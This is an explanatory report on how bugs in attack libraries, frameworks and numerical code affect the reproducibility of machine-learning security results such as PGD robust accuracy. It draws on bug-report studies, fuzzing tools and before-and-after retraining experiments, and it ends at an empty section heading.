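# Reproducibility of machine-learning security experiments and the effect of library software bugs

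## What machine-learning security experiments measure and the software they run on

Machine-learning security is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail and how to prevent it. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attack a model, count how often the attack works, and compare that count with the one for a different model or attack. Most researchers use other people's packages of ready-made attacks, frameworks for training and running models, and underlying numerical libraries. A bug in any of this software can change the count in every study that uses it, often without an error message. Bugs can therefore affect both whether other people can reproduce a count and whether it was right in the first place.

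### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Much of this work concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the typical case, in which the model puts the picture in a different class because of a change that a person cannot see.

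The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make. Researchers most often measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within that budget. Its complement is the attack success rate (ASR), which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack implementations, write as

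$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[d_x\le\varepsilon],\qquad \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=1-\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon).$$

D is the test set of inputs x with true labels y, and d_x is the size of the change the attack used to fool the model on x. The bracketed term is 1 if d_x is within ε and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 unmodified images, and an attack fools it on 400 more. The attack success rate is 48%, the robust accuracy is 52%, and the accuracy without an attack is 92%. Robust accuracy equals 100% minus the attack success rate only if the successes include the 80 images that needed no change.

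Robust accuracy strictly covers every possible change within the budget, but no attack tries them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because each adversarial example it finds is a real failure of the model, but it can miss failures on other inputs. If the step size is badly chosen or the attack takes too few steps, the bound can be far above the true value.

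### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a test of robustness. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. PGD starts from an image x⁰ with true label y and repeats one update:

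$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x^0,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output of the model f_θ gets further from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range around the original image back to the edge of that range.

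With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth step would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Implementations also clip the result to the range of valid pixel values, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

The starting point of the search can affect the result, so evaluators usually start the attack at a random point inside the budget and repeat it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, ran 20 steps with three random restarts on pictures of clothing and kept the worst outcome for each image. Mądry and colleagues had earlier restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, stronger adversarial examples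 might exist. Their evidence also concerns the algorithm rather than any particular implementation of it, and Cinà and colleagues found that packaged versions of the same attack can give significantly different results.

A longer search usually finds more adversarial examples, so a fair comparison of attacks also needs a query budget, which limits how many forward and backward passes through the model each attack may use. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Twenty PGD steps from each of three starting points take about 120 passes per image, because each step uses one forward and one backward pass. Counting steps instead of passes would be misleading, because some attacks use extra passes within a step to tune their settings.

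A jailbreak test measures how often prompts designed to get around a language model's restrictions make it produce content that it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a simple text-matching program or another model) marks as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends on the chosen requests, the judge and the system's settings as well as on the attack and the model.

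### From the script to the GPU

A single PGD step passes through several layers of software. The top layer is the study's own script, which loads the model and the images and sets ε, α and the number of steps. The script usually calls an attack library such as Foolbox, CleverHans or ART, which provides ready-made attacks. The library's loop gets the gradient from a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Frameworks define, train and run models, and they compute gradients automatically.

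The framework calls numerical libraries for the heavy arithmetic, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural-network operations. These libraries contain kernels, small compiled programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU). Several kernels may perform the same multiplication in different ways. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how cuBLAS selects one based on the GPU's design and the shapes of the matrices. The script's author normally does not choose the kernel.

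Experiments on language models also use a tokenizer and an inference engine. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that a model takes as input. The inference engine, such as vLLM, runs the trained model efficiently, usually by handling many requests in one batch.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a PGD attack fools a model on fewer images than it should. The researcher may have typed 0.8/255 instead of 8/255, an error in the study's own code that affects only that study. Or the attack library may shrink every perturbation to half the requested ε. This would be a library bug, a defect in shared software that can affect everyone who uses the same version. In *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021) noted that empirical studies of machine-learning bugs had mostly looked at applications built on the frameworks, and they knew of only one that examined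 defects inside a framework.

A poor default setting is harder to classify, because the library may do exactly what its documentation describes. For example, an attack may run only five steps by default when the model takes twenty to fool. The published robust accuracy is then too high, and so is the figure obtained by anyone else who uses the default on a similar model.

Nondeterminism means differences between runs that have the same code, data and settings. For example, an attack might fool the model on 481 images in one run and 478 in the next. Repeating the run and reporting the spread deals with this variation reasonably well, but it doesn't help with a bug that halves ε in every run.

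A fault's symptoms matter as much as its location. A crash stops the run, so the researcher knows a result is missing. A silent bug causes wrong or wasteful behaviour without a crash or an error message, and the run still ends with a plausible number. Cinà and colleagues found both kinds of fault when they tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Some faults stopped an attack from running, while others let it finish with worse adversarial examples than it could have found.

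### Why two runs can differ

Rivera-Landos and colleagues list seven sources of variation and trace them to randomness, software versions and floating-point arithmetic. Five of the seven sources matter most for security experiments.

- The seed is the number that starts a random number generator. It fixes a model's initial weights and PGD's random starting points. A script that never sets it can get new draws on every run. Even a fixed seed has limits: Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, an account of a training run that outsiders can check step by step, point out that one seed yields different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on an NVIDIA GPU and on Apple's graphics chips.
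- Data order affects training, because a model updates its weights after each small group of examples. Loading data with several parallel workers adds more generators that need seeds.
- Software versions change the arithmetic as well as the features. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page that its maintainers last updated in October 2025, offers no guarantee of identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms.
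- Threading, the division of work among parallel processes, can change the order in which a program combines partial results.
- Hardware differs in how it rounds. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, gave an image generator the same prompts on two types of NVIDIA GPU and got no two identical images, although exact repeats on one machine matched to the last bit; changing only the batch altered most models' images too.

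Several of these sources act through the order of additions. In school arithmetic the order makes no difference. A computer, however, commonly stores a number in 32 bits, which hold about seven significant decimal digits, and it rounds after every operation. Near 100,000,000 the neighbouring numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and two orders of the same sum give two answers:

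(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Real models rarely produce such an extreme case, but a matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a GPU splits each sum into parts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates the effect of order with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, even at a higher precision than 32 bits.

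In another Thinking Machines test, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave identical bits each time, because the same kernel added the same numbers in the same order. The order changes when the library picks a different kernel, or when a kernel lets each processor core add its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. A language model's forward pass doesn't need to add numbers in order of completion, according to Thinking Machines, but some common backward-pass code still does. Gradient attacks depend on backward passes, so they may be more exposed to these differences than ordinary use of a model. PGD's sign function can also enlarge a rounding difference. If a gradient entry is almost zero, a change in its last digit can flip its sign and move that pixel a full step in the opposite direction.

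PyTorch has a setting that selects deterministic operations where they exist. Where none exists, it stops with an error at operations that PyTorch's developers have marked as nondeterministic, whose results could otherwise vary without warning. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on repeatable inference, notes that such settings in PyTorch and TensorFlow apply to only a subset of operations, and they do not make results match across different GPU models.

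### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a study's results again using its authors' artifact, which is the code, data, models and instructions they released with the paper. Replication means testing the finding with an independent implementation. Different fields have used the two words in opposite senses, so readers of older papers have to check which sense is meant. Donaghy and colleagues use a stricter definition from engineering, in which a computation is deterministic if it repeats exactly on one machine, and reproducible only if it gives the same bits on different hardware.

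The distinction between reproduction and replication matters for library bugs because a successful reproduction can repeat the bug. If the artifact pins the faulty version of an attack library, a second team will get the same inflated robust accuracy, perhaps to the last digit. A replication is more likely to expose the bug, but only if the new implementation does not call the same library.

### Which way the errors point

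Faults in attack software tend to make defences look stronger than they are, so combining many studies would not average out the error as it partly would if faults raised and lowered results equally often. A bug that weakens an attack leaves adversarial examples unfound, which raises the measured robust accuracy. A bug can also inflate the attack success rate, as a broken projection step could by letting changes exceed ε, but anyone can catch this by measuring the distance between the altered image and the original. That check cannot reveal an example the attack missed, because there is no altered image to measure. Jailbreak tests lack this simple check, and a faulty judge can miscount in either direction.

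Researchers who propose a defence are often the people best placed to notice that it was tested with a weak attack, but they have little reason to doubt a good result. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that appeared robust under relatively weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Croce and colleagues re-tested defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. For almost all of the models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Neither finding shows how much of the gap came from bugs, because a correctly implemented attack with poor settings also overstates robustness.

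Bugs can bias comparisons between methods in a similar way. If a bug weakens the baseline, which is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one, the new method looks better. For example, a bug that weakens the PGD attack leads researchers to overestimate every defence they test with it, and also makes any new attack they compare with it look like an advance.

Experiments tend to overestimate the time and computation a method needs, because code that does unnecessary work can still reach the right answer while running longer and using more electricity. A query budget doesn't reveal this inefficiency unless it adds extra passes through the model, since a slow pass counts the same as a fast one. Running time does reveal it, but sensible precautions can also increase running time. For example, deterministic operations in PyTorch are often slower than the alternatives. Readers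 may easily mistake the running time of an inefficient implementation for the time the method itself requires.

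## What bug reports and automated tests show about library defects

Public bug reports are the main evidence that machine-learning libraries contain silent bugs. Most of these libraries keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can open a public thread, called an issue, to describe a problem. Researchers have read hundreds of these issues to learn what goes wrong and how long repairs take. Issues cover only bugs that somebody noticed, so software engineers also write programs that search for unreported bugs.

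### Silent bugs in TensorFlow

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) was the first study devoted to silent bugs in a framework. The team collected 1,168 closed issues labelled "bug" from TensorFlow's repository that concerned Keras, TensorFlow's high-level programming interface. Three team members read every issue separately. They kept an issue only if the developers had acknowledged the fault, someone had reproduced it, the program kept running despite it, and a later version fixed it. All three voted to keep 57 issues. After discussion they added 26 of the 38 issues that had two votes, then dropped six, mostly duplicates and users' own mistakes, which left 77.

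About 7% of the reports met the criteria, but this does not measure how common silent bugs are. The criteria exclude bugs that are still open or that no one could reproduce, and bugs that no one noticed were never reported. Developers had fixed all 77 bugs, so the list matters today mainly for the kinds of fault it contains and for old papers that used the affected versions.

| Category | Bugs | Example |
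|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The average loss is wrong when the last batch is smaller than the others |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | Training continues after the user sets the learning rate to zero |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar floods the screen with "=" signs |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after the user saves a model and loads it again |
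| Wrong shape | 6 | Keras gives the wrong output dimensions for a custom layer |
| Performance degradation | 4 | Repeated evaluation fills the memory and runs 25 times slower than in TensorFlow 1 |
| Wrong structure | 3 | Keras creates duplicate layers when the user wraps one model in another |

Tambon and colleagues also rated each bug's impact from 1 to 4. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, level 2 bugs affect the information the user receives about the model, level 3 bugs affect the model's operation, such as its speed or settings, and level 4 bugs affect its results. Thirteen of the wrong-calculation bugs and six of the save-and-reload bugs reached level 4. Someone writing a paper might rank the bugs differently. The bug that miscalculates the average loss is rated only 2 because it does not harm the model, but the paper may report that loss.

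The team then surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, recruited through Reddit and 4,187 emails. Nearly three quarters considered silent bugs more problematic than crashes and other obvious failures, but people who care about such bugs were probably more likely to answer, so the exact share means little. The most widely encountered category was performance degradation, which 55% of respondents had met, yet it accounts for only four of the 77 reported bugs. Perhaps people put up with a slow program instead of reporting it. Wrong results can also escape notice, as one respondent admitted: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

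### Frameworks for training large models

Keras in 2021 was a tool for fairly small models. Large language models need many GPUs at once, and developers often train them with specialised frameworks such as DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in these three frameworks. Each bug had a closed issue linked to a merged pull request, a proposed code change that the maintainers had accepted.

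Crashes, incorrect output and failed installations were the most common symptoms. The most common causes were misuse of programming interfaces, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing input checks. Almost every cause could produce any of the main symptoms, so symptoms do little to help developers find the fault.

Several of the incorrect-output bugs could plausibly affect an experiment without anyone noticing. Colossal-AI kept loading the same prompts instead of moving on to new ones. DeepSpeed applied a learning-rate change too late, so training continued at the default rate. Another DeepSpeed bug gave different answers to identical inputs, even with a fixed seed. The cause was faulty logic in the code that tracks word positions and combines operations, but a researcher could easily have blamed ordinary nondeterminism and averaged over several runs. Fixing it took about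 two weeks and 1,155 lines of code.

Most repairs were much smaller, and nearly half (48%) changed ten lines or fewer. Only about 6% of the bugs both stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments. A small repair can still fix a large error. For example, Colossal-AI's developers had set a communication buffer to 12T, which slowed training, and they corrected it to 12MB.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined 849 issues from the same three frameworks but excluded any with a linked pull request. The sample therefore consists mostly of problems that users solved without a change to the framework. The most common remedy (37%) was to fix software versions and dependencies. The hardest quarter of the issues stayed open for more than 67 days and drew more than six comments.

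The two samples together give a rough idea of how often a bug report leads to a recorded repair. Ma and colleagues started from 1,569 closed bug reports without a linked pull request, while Yu and colleagues found 308 with a merged one, about one in six of the combined total. This ratio is approximate because the teams may have collected their data at different times, but it suggests that the label "bug" is weak evidence of a library defect. It also gives users who meet a real defect good reason to suspect their own setup first.

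### Reproducing a reported bug

Developers usually need to reproduce a bug before they can fix it, which can require expensive equipment. Yu and colleagues describe a DeepSpeed error that appeared only with a very large model on eight high-end GPUs and 1,024 gigabytes of memory. Another user tried to trigger it on a smaller machine, but the program hung for an hour without producing the error.

In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) reproduced 148 of 165 bugs, although they cite an often-repeated finding from earlier work that only 3% of deep-learning bugs are reproducible. Almost none of the reports worked as posted, so the team had to invent input data, add missing import statements and guess settings such as the number of training rounds. They also drew part of their sample from a collection of bugs that other researchers had already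 reproduced, which favours a high success rate.

The two figures probably differ because they reflect different amounts of effort. Few reports contain enough information to reproduce a bug directly, but a patient expert can often work out the rest. In a trial with 22 developers, those who received the team's advice on what to add reproduced about 23% more bugs and took about 24% less time. Most of these bugs came from questions about people's own programs, so the success rate could be lower for defects inside a library.

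### From the issue to the release note

A wrong-result bug in Keras miscalculated average loss by giving batches of different sizes equal weight. A user evaluated a model on three examples with a batch size of two, so Keras processed one batch of two and one batch of one. If the average loss were 10 in the first batch and 9 in the second, the correct average over the three examples would be (10 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 3, or about 9.67, but Keras would report 9.5.

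The user opened issue 38596 with a short program that showed the error. TensorFlow developers usually then try to reproduce the behaviour, tag the issue as a bug, and link to a version that fixes it before closing the thread. A later commit corrected the average. Ideally, developers explain such a change in a pull request and mention it in the next version's release notes, so that users learn their earlier numbers may be wrong.

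Tambon and colleagues could find a specific fixing commit for only 29 of the 77 bugs they studied. Most of the others disappeared in a later version, probably as a side effect of another fix. Maintainers generally compile release notes from the changes they know they made, so they are unlikely to list a bug they fixed by accident.

The save-and-reload bug in the table may have been misdiagnosed. Tambon and colleagues attribute it to a change in the model's weights, but a fault in how Keras calculated accuracy after reloading fits the user's printed output better. After reloading, the loss was still zero, but the accuracy had dropped to 50%. With the loss function in this example, a loss of zero means that the model answered every question correctly with full confidence, so its accuracy should have been 100%. The difference matters to anyone who used the affected version, because damaged weights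 would spoil every later experiment on the model, while a calculation fault would make only the reported accuracy wrong.

### Security flaws have public identifiers

Software engineers have a better system for security vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could use to crash or take over a computer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each listed flaw a public number, which scanning programs use to warn people who have an affected version.

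Coverage is patchy even for security flaws. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) identified 683 vulnerabilities in seven libraries, including 250 in TensorFlow. It lists 36 CVE numbers, all for TensorFlow, and gives no count for the other six libraries. Some of the flaws could also corrupt results. In an integer overflow, for example, a number too large for its storage space can wrap around to a negative value.

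Silent bugs, which produce wrong results without crashing, rarely get CVE numbers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used an automated search to find 79 new bugs in three frameworks. Eleven crashes received CVE numbers, but only one of the 31 silent bugs did.

Neither system has a step for notifying researchers whose papers are affected. GitHub sends updates to people who follow an issue, and a scanner checks the software on a particular machine. A researcher who has moved on would have to come across the fix by chance and still know which version the old experiment used. As a partial remedy, *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) proposes that inventories of AI systems record the exact version of any robustness-testing tool, the framework versions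 it supports and the other software it needs. Someone would still have to search these records, but they would make it possible to find which results a bug might affect.

### Who maintains the attack libraries

A bug report also helps only if a maintainer acts on it. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived (made read-only by its owner). ART was among the active tools. CleverHans, Foolbox and AutoAttack were inactive, although CleverHans had the most GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) of the 28. The team estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about three years and five months of their first commit.

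A library can be inactive without being broken or abandoned. A finished tool may need few changes, and anyone who wants to reproduce an old result may prefer code that has stayed the same. But PyTorch and TensorFlow keep changing, so an attack library that no one updates may stop working with new versions or, worse, keep running but behave differently. New bug reports may also go unanswered.

Active maintenance doesn't guarantee that issues are closed quickly. Issues in ART took an average of 173 days to close, compared with 149 for Foolbox and 80 for CleverHans. These averages cover each project's whole history and every kind of request, from questions to new features, so they don't show how long a bug that produces wrong results would stay open.

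### How automated tests look for silent bugs

An automated test needs an input and a rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether the output is wrong. A simple oracle is enough for crashes, because the program stops. For a silent bug, the test must establish what the right output would have been, which depends on the function. Zhang and colleagues sorted silent bugs into nine types and found a general oracle for only one of them, wrong gradients. For three others, a general oracle catches numerical differences but not other faults. The remaining five types need a new oracle for each case, so testers rely on several partial methods.

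One way to test a library is to run the same operation on two back ends, such as a CPU and a GPU, and compare the outputs. The tester does not need to know the right answer, because two correct implementations should agree. However, the comparison misses any mistake that both back ends share. The Keras averaging bug, for instance, would give 9.5 on either one. Comparing two versions of a framework also misses bugs present in both.

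Gradients allow a more independent check. A framework calculates gradients with rules from calculus, but a tester can also estimate a gradient by nudging the input up and down by a small amount h:

$$f'(x)\approx\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the exact gradient is 3 × 2² = 12. With h = 0.01, the finite-difference estimate is (2.01³ − 1.99³) / 0.02 = (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02 = 12.0001. If a faulty library dropped the factor of 3 and returned 4, comparing that result with the estimate would reveal the error. Such checks matter for PGD because wrong gradients can weaken the attack.

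The check is slow for large inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so checking the gradient for one image takes 6,144 forward passes, whereas the framework computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. Testers therefore usually apply the check to single functions and small inputs.

A third approach checks relations that must hold between outputs, even when the correct outputs are unknown. Saving and reloading a model should not change its accuracy. Multiplying a by b should give the same result as multiplying b by a. A loss of zero should go with perfect accuracy, a relation that casts doubt on the diagnosis of the reload bug. Similar checks can reveal a failing attack, since a larger perturbation budget should not lower the attack success rate. Tambon and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from compiler testing, in which testers alter a program in ways that should not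 affect its output for a given input, then check whether that output changes.

All these methods need test programs. Fuzzing generates them automatically in large numbers, often with unusual inputs such as empty arrays or extreme values. Most fuzzers for machine-learning libraries look for crashes or differences between CPU and GPU results, because those checks work for many functions without adjustment.

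### Tolerances can hide bugs and invent them

Because of rounding, a test that demanded identical outputs would fail constantly. Testers instead allow a tolerance. PyTorch's standard comparison function, for example, accepts two numbers a and b as equal if

$$|a-b|\le \text{atol}+\text{rtol}\times|b|$$

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is one that grows with the size of the number.

A test with a loose tolerance can miss a real bug. The Keras averaging error was obvious with three examples, but it would be harder to notice if a user evaluated 10,000 images in batches of 64, which makes 156 full batches and a last batch of 16. If the average loss in the last batch is 1 higher than in the others, the bug raises the reported loss by only 1/157 − 16/10,000, or about 0.005, so a test that allows a difference of 0.01 would pass.

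A strict tolerance can flag correct code, because the gradient estimate itself contains errors. Making h smaller reduces them only up to a point. With h = 0.00000001 and 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds both 2 + h and 2 − h to exactly 2, so the estimated gradient of x³ is 0 instead of 12. Testers avoid this by using more precise numbers for the check. Sharp corners in a function cause mismatches at any precision. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At zero, the estimate is always 0.5, while PyTorch returns 0 by convention, so the two differ even though there is no bug.

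Even experts can take a while to decide whether a numerical difference is a bug. Zhang and colleagues reported that an attention function, a central component of language models, gave different gradients after PyTorch's compiler had optimised it. PyTorch's developers first marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler had only changed the rounding and that the difference was acceptable. This standard may be right for training, where small errors tend to matter little, but it is less clearly right for PGD, whose sign function can enlarge rounding differences.

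### Using old bugs to find new ones

Zhang and colleagues built their tool, TransFuzz, on the idea that similar functions tend to have similar bugs. They tested this on 100 PyTorch issues about silent errors. The more similar two functions and their circumstances were, the more similar the checks for their bugs tended to be, with a moderate correlation of 0.56. A language model wrote all the descriptions being compared, so some of the similarity may come from its wording.

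TransFuzz starts from past bug reports and used 7,466 of them to search for silent bugs in PyTorch. For each report, a language model identifies the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and a check that would reveal it. The tool then ranks other functions by how closely their descriptions match that of the faulty one. A language model writes a test program for each of the ten closest matches, adapting the conditions and the check. If any test reveals a new bug, TransFuzz tests the next ten matches and also tries functions similar to the one that failed. Otherwise it stops.

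Many of these tests raise false alarms, because a rule that holds for one function may not hold for another. One old bug made a × b differ from b × a when users ran PyTorch's compiler. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that computes remainders, where order matters (5 divided by 3 leaves 2, but 3 divided by 5 leaves 3). Simply asking a language model whether a failed test had found a real bug helped little. When the model said yes, it was right about 31% of the time, in a sample where 28% of the cases were real bugs.

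The team therefore added a longer validation process. TransFuzz first records the values of variables while the test runs. A language model uses this record to compare the new failure with the old one, and considers whether the test's check could fail even if the function were correct. It also works out why developers accepted the original report as a bug, and whether the same reasoning applies to the new case. The model must then argue against its own verdict before giving a final answer. TransFuzz repeats each of these checks three times and discards the case if any repetition fails.

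The search found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, along with 48 crashes across PyTorch, TensorFlow and the Chinese framework MindSpore. The PyTorch search produced 35,909 test programs and cost $89 in language-model fees. About 29% of the silent-bug reports were false alarms. The search used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Twenty-three of the 31 silent bugs had existed for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of them. PyTorch's own tests had missed them too. Several involved functions that set random seeds, which did not work as expected with PyTorch's compiler. These bugs are especially awkward for reproducibility because they can affect researchers who set the seed as good practice recommends. Another bug gave a wrong gradient for hardswish, a function that some image classifiers use.

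Fewer of the 31 bugs seem likely to affect published research. Seven were misleading messages, which may waste a user's time but leave the results intact. Others affected functions that few studies call, such as those for Intel's graphics chips. Only four were classified as wrong outputs, although some of the other types can also change a numerical result.

### From a defect to a published number

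Neither bug reports nor automated tests show how many published results are wrong. Both typically demonstrate a bug with a tiny program built to trigger it; the one in the report on the reload bug uses only four data points. Whether a bug affected a particular paper depends on the version the researchers used, the functions they called and the exact conditions of the experiment. For example, the Keras averaging bug changes the reported loss for 10,000 images in batches of 64, but has no effect with batches of 100, because 10,000 divides evenly by 100. If a paper gives neither the software version nor the batch size, readers cannot tell whether the bug affected its results. Even when a study clearly met the conditions for a bug, the size of the error usually remains unknown until someone runs the experiment again without the bug.

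## Training the same model before and after a bug fix

The most direct way to measure a bug's effect on a result is to train the same model with the faulty software and with the corrected software, then compare the two. In 2021 Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam did this for 18 bugs in PyTorch and found no effect that they could attribute to any of them. The same year, Anshuman Suri retrained attack-resistant image classifiers after a fault in data loading became widely known, and measured gains of up to half a percentage point. The null result is narrower than the number of bugs suggests, and Suri's gains could be due to chance.

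### Eighteen PyTorch bugs

Rivera-Landos and colleagues took their bugs from the release notes for PyTorch 1.1.0 to 1.6.0. They preferred release notes to GitHub issues because the label on an issue can be wrong or change later. The bug-fix sections of the notes yielded 737 bugs, which the team narrowed down in four steps:

- They removed bugs that stopped PyTorch from compiling, crashed the program or came from a user's own code, which left 439 silent bugs.
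- Three people read through the 439 and kept 115. They rejected bugs that occurred only on ordinary processors, where training might take too long, and bugs for which they could find no affected application. They favoured faults in gradients and mathematical functions.
- They managed to build both the faulty and the corrected version of PyTorch for 49 bugs.
- They tried to run experiments on all 49 and analysed 18. The paper also gives the number excluded at this step as 39, which would leave only ten, but its results table does list 18 bugs.

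The two versions in each pair differed by a single commit, or recorded change to the code. Official releases would have been easier to install, but they combine each fix with many other changes. PyTorch 1.9, for example, includes more than 3,400 commits made since version 1.8, according to its release notes.

The team trained the image network VGG-X on CIFAR-10, aiming for 50 runs with each version. VGG-X is small by current standards, with about 15 million parameters, and it reached an accuracy of 70–74%. All runs for a given bug used the same seed, data split and type of GPU. Nondeterminism still made the results vary a little, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.51 percentage points.

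The team compared the versions using the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the runs by accuracy and checks whether one version's runs tend to rank higher. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equivalent. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Seventeen of the 18 bugs made no significant difference to accuracy or to three related measures. The exception was the bug corrected by fix 31433, with a p-value of 0.033 for accuracy. However, this fix changed the code for LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text, and VGG-X contains no LSTMs. The team treated the result as an outlier and concluded they had no evidence that the bugs affected the trained models.

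### How sensitive the experiment was

A single significant result among 18 is unsurprising. If none of the bugs had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60.$$

Chance may not be the whole explanation, though. A common correction for 18 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The accuracy result does not meet this threshold. The p-value for precision, another measure, was 0.0024, which does meet it, but would not if the correction also accounted for testing four measures per bug. Another possible explanation is that the two sets of runs differed in some way besides the fix. Only 43 of the corrected version's 50 runs finished, so something evidently went wrong during that experiment.

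The experiment could detect fairly small effects. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points and 50 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.3\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}=0.06\text{ points}.$$

A test like this has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.17 points (2.8 times the standard error), or 17 images in a test set of 10,000. For the noisiest experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.51, the difference detectable at the same rate is about 0.29 points. Many published improvements are larger than that, so finding no significant difference would be reassuring.

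But the calculation applies only if VGG-X ran the faulty code under the conditions that trigger the bug. Rivera-Landos and colleagues did not confirm that it did, which they called "a huge limitation". Their selection included at least one bug that VGG-X could not have triggered, the one corrected by the LSTM fix.

A bug may affect training only under very specific conditions. *DepRadar* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing how library fixes affect users' programs, gives an example from Transformers, a popular library of language models. The bug could make the attention calculation numerically unstable, but only if the user had switched on a faster method called FlashAttention-2 without setting a particular scaling value. Without that combination, any difference between training runs before and after the fix would be noise, even across a hundred runs.

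Using one seed per bug reduces the noise, but it also means that every run starts from the same initial weights and learns from the same images. The experiment could therefore miss a bug that does harm only from other starting points.

In three further comparisons, the faulty and corrected versions ran with different seeds because cloud machines shut down unexpectedly and lost the original ones. The team discarded these comparisons, but all three had shown significant differences, so the test could detect a real change in training conditions. The bugs were probably not responsible, because the seed also controlled which images went into the training and test sets. This means that 50 runs at one seed and 50 at another can differ significantly even if the two versions of the software are equally good.

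The experiment also measured accuracy only on unmodified images, which may be a poor guide to robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. They then measured the share of images for which a verification program could prove that no change within the perturbation budget would fool the network. That share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

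This is their most extreme result. It comes from 100 images at the budget where the networks differed most, and on a second dataset, of pictures of Mars, the spread was at most 11.8 points. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some of the spread may reflect how easy each network was to verify. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained to resist attacks may vary less. Even so, two networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in what can be proved about their robustness. A PyTorch bug might make a model easier to attack without changing the accuracy that Rivera-Landos and colleagues measured.

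### Random numbers that repeated

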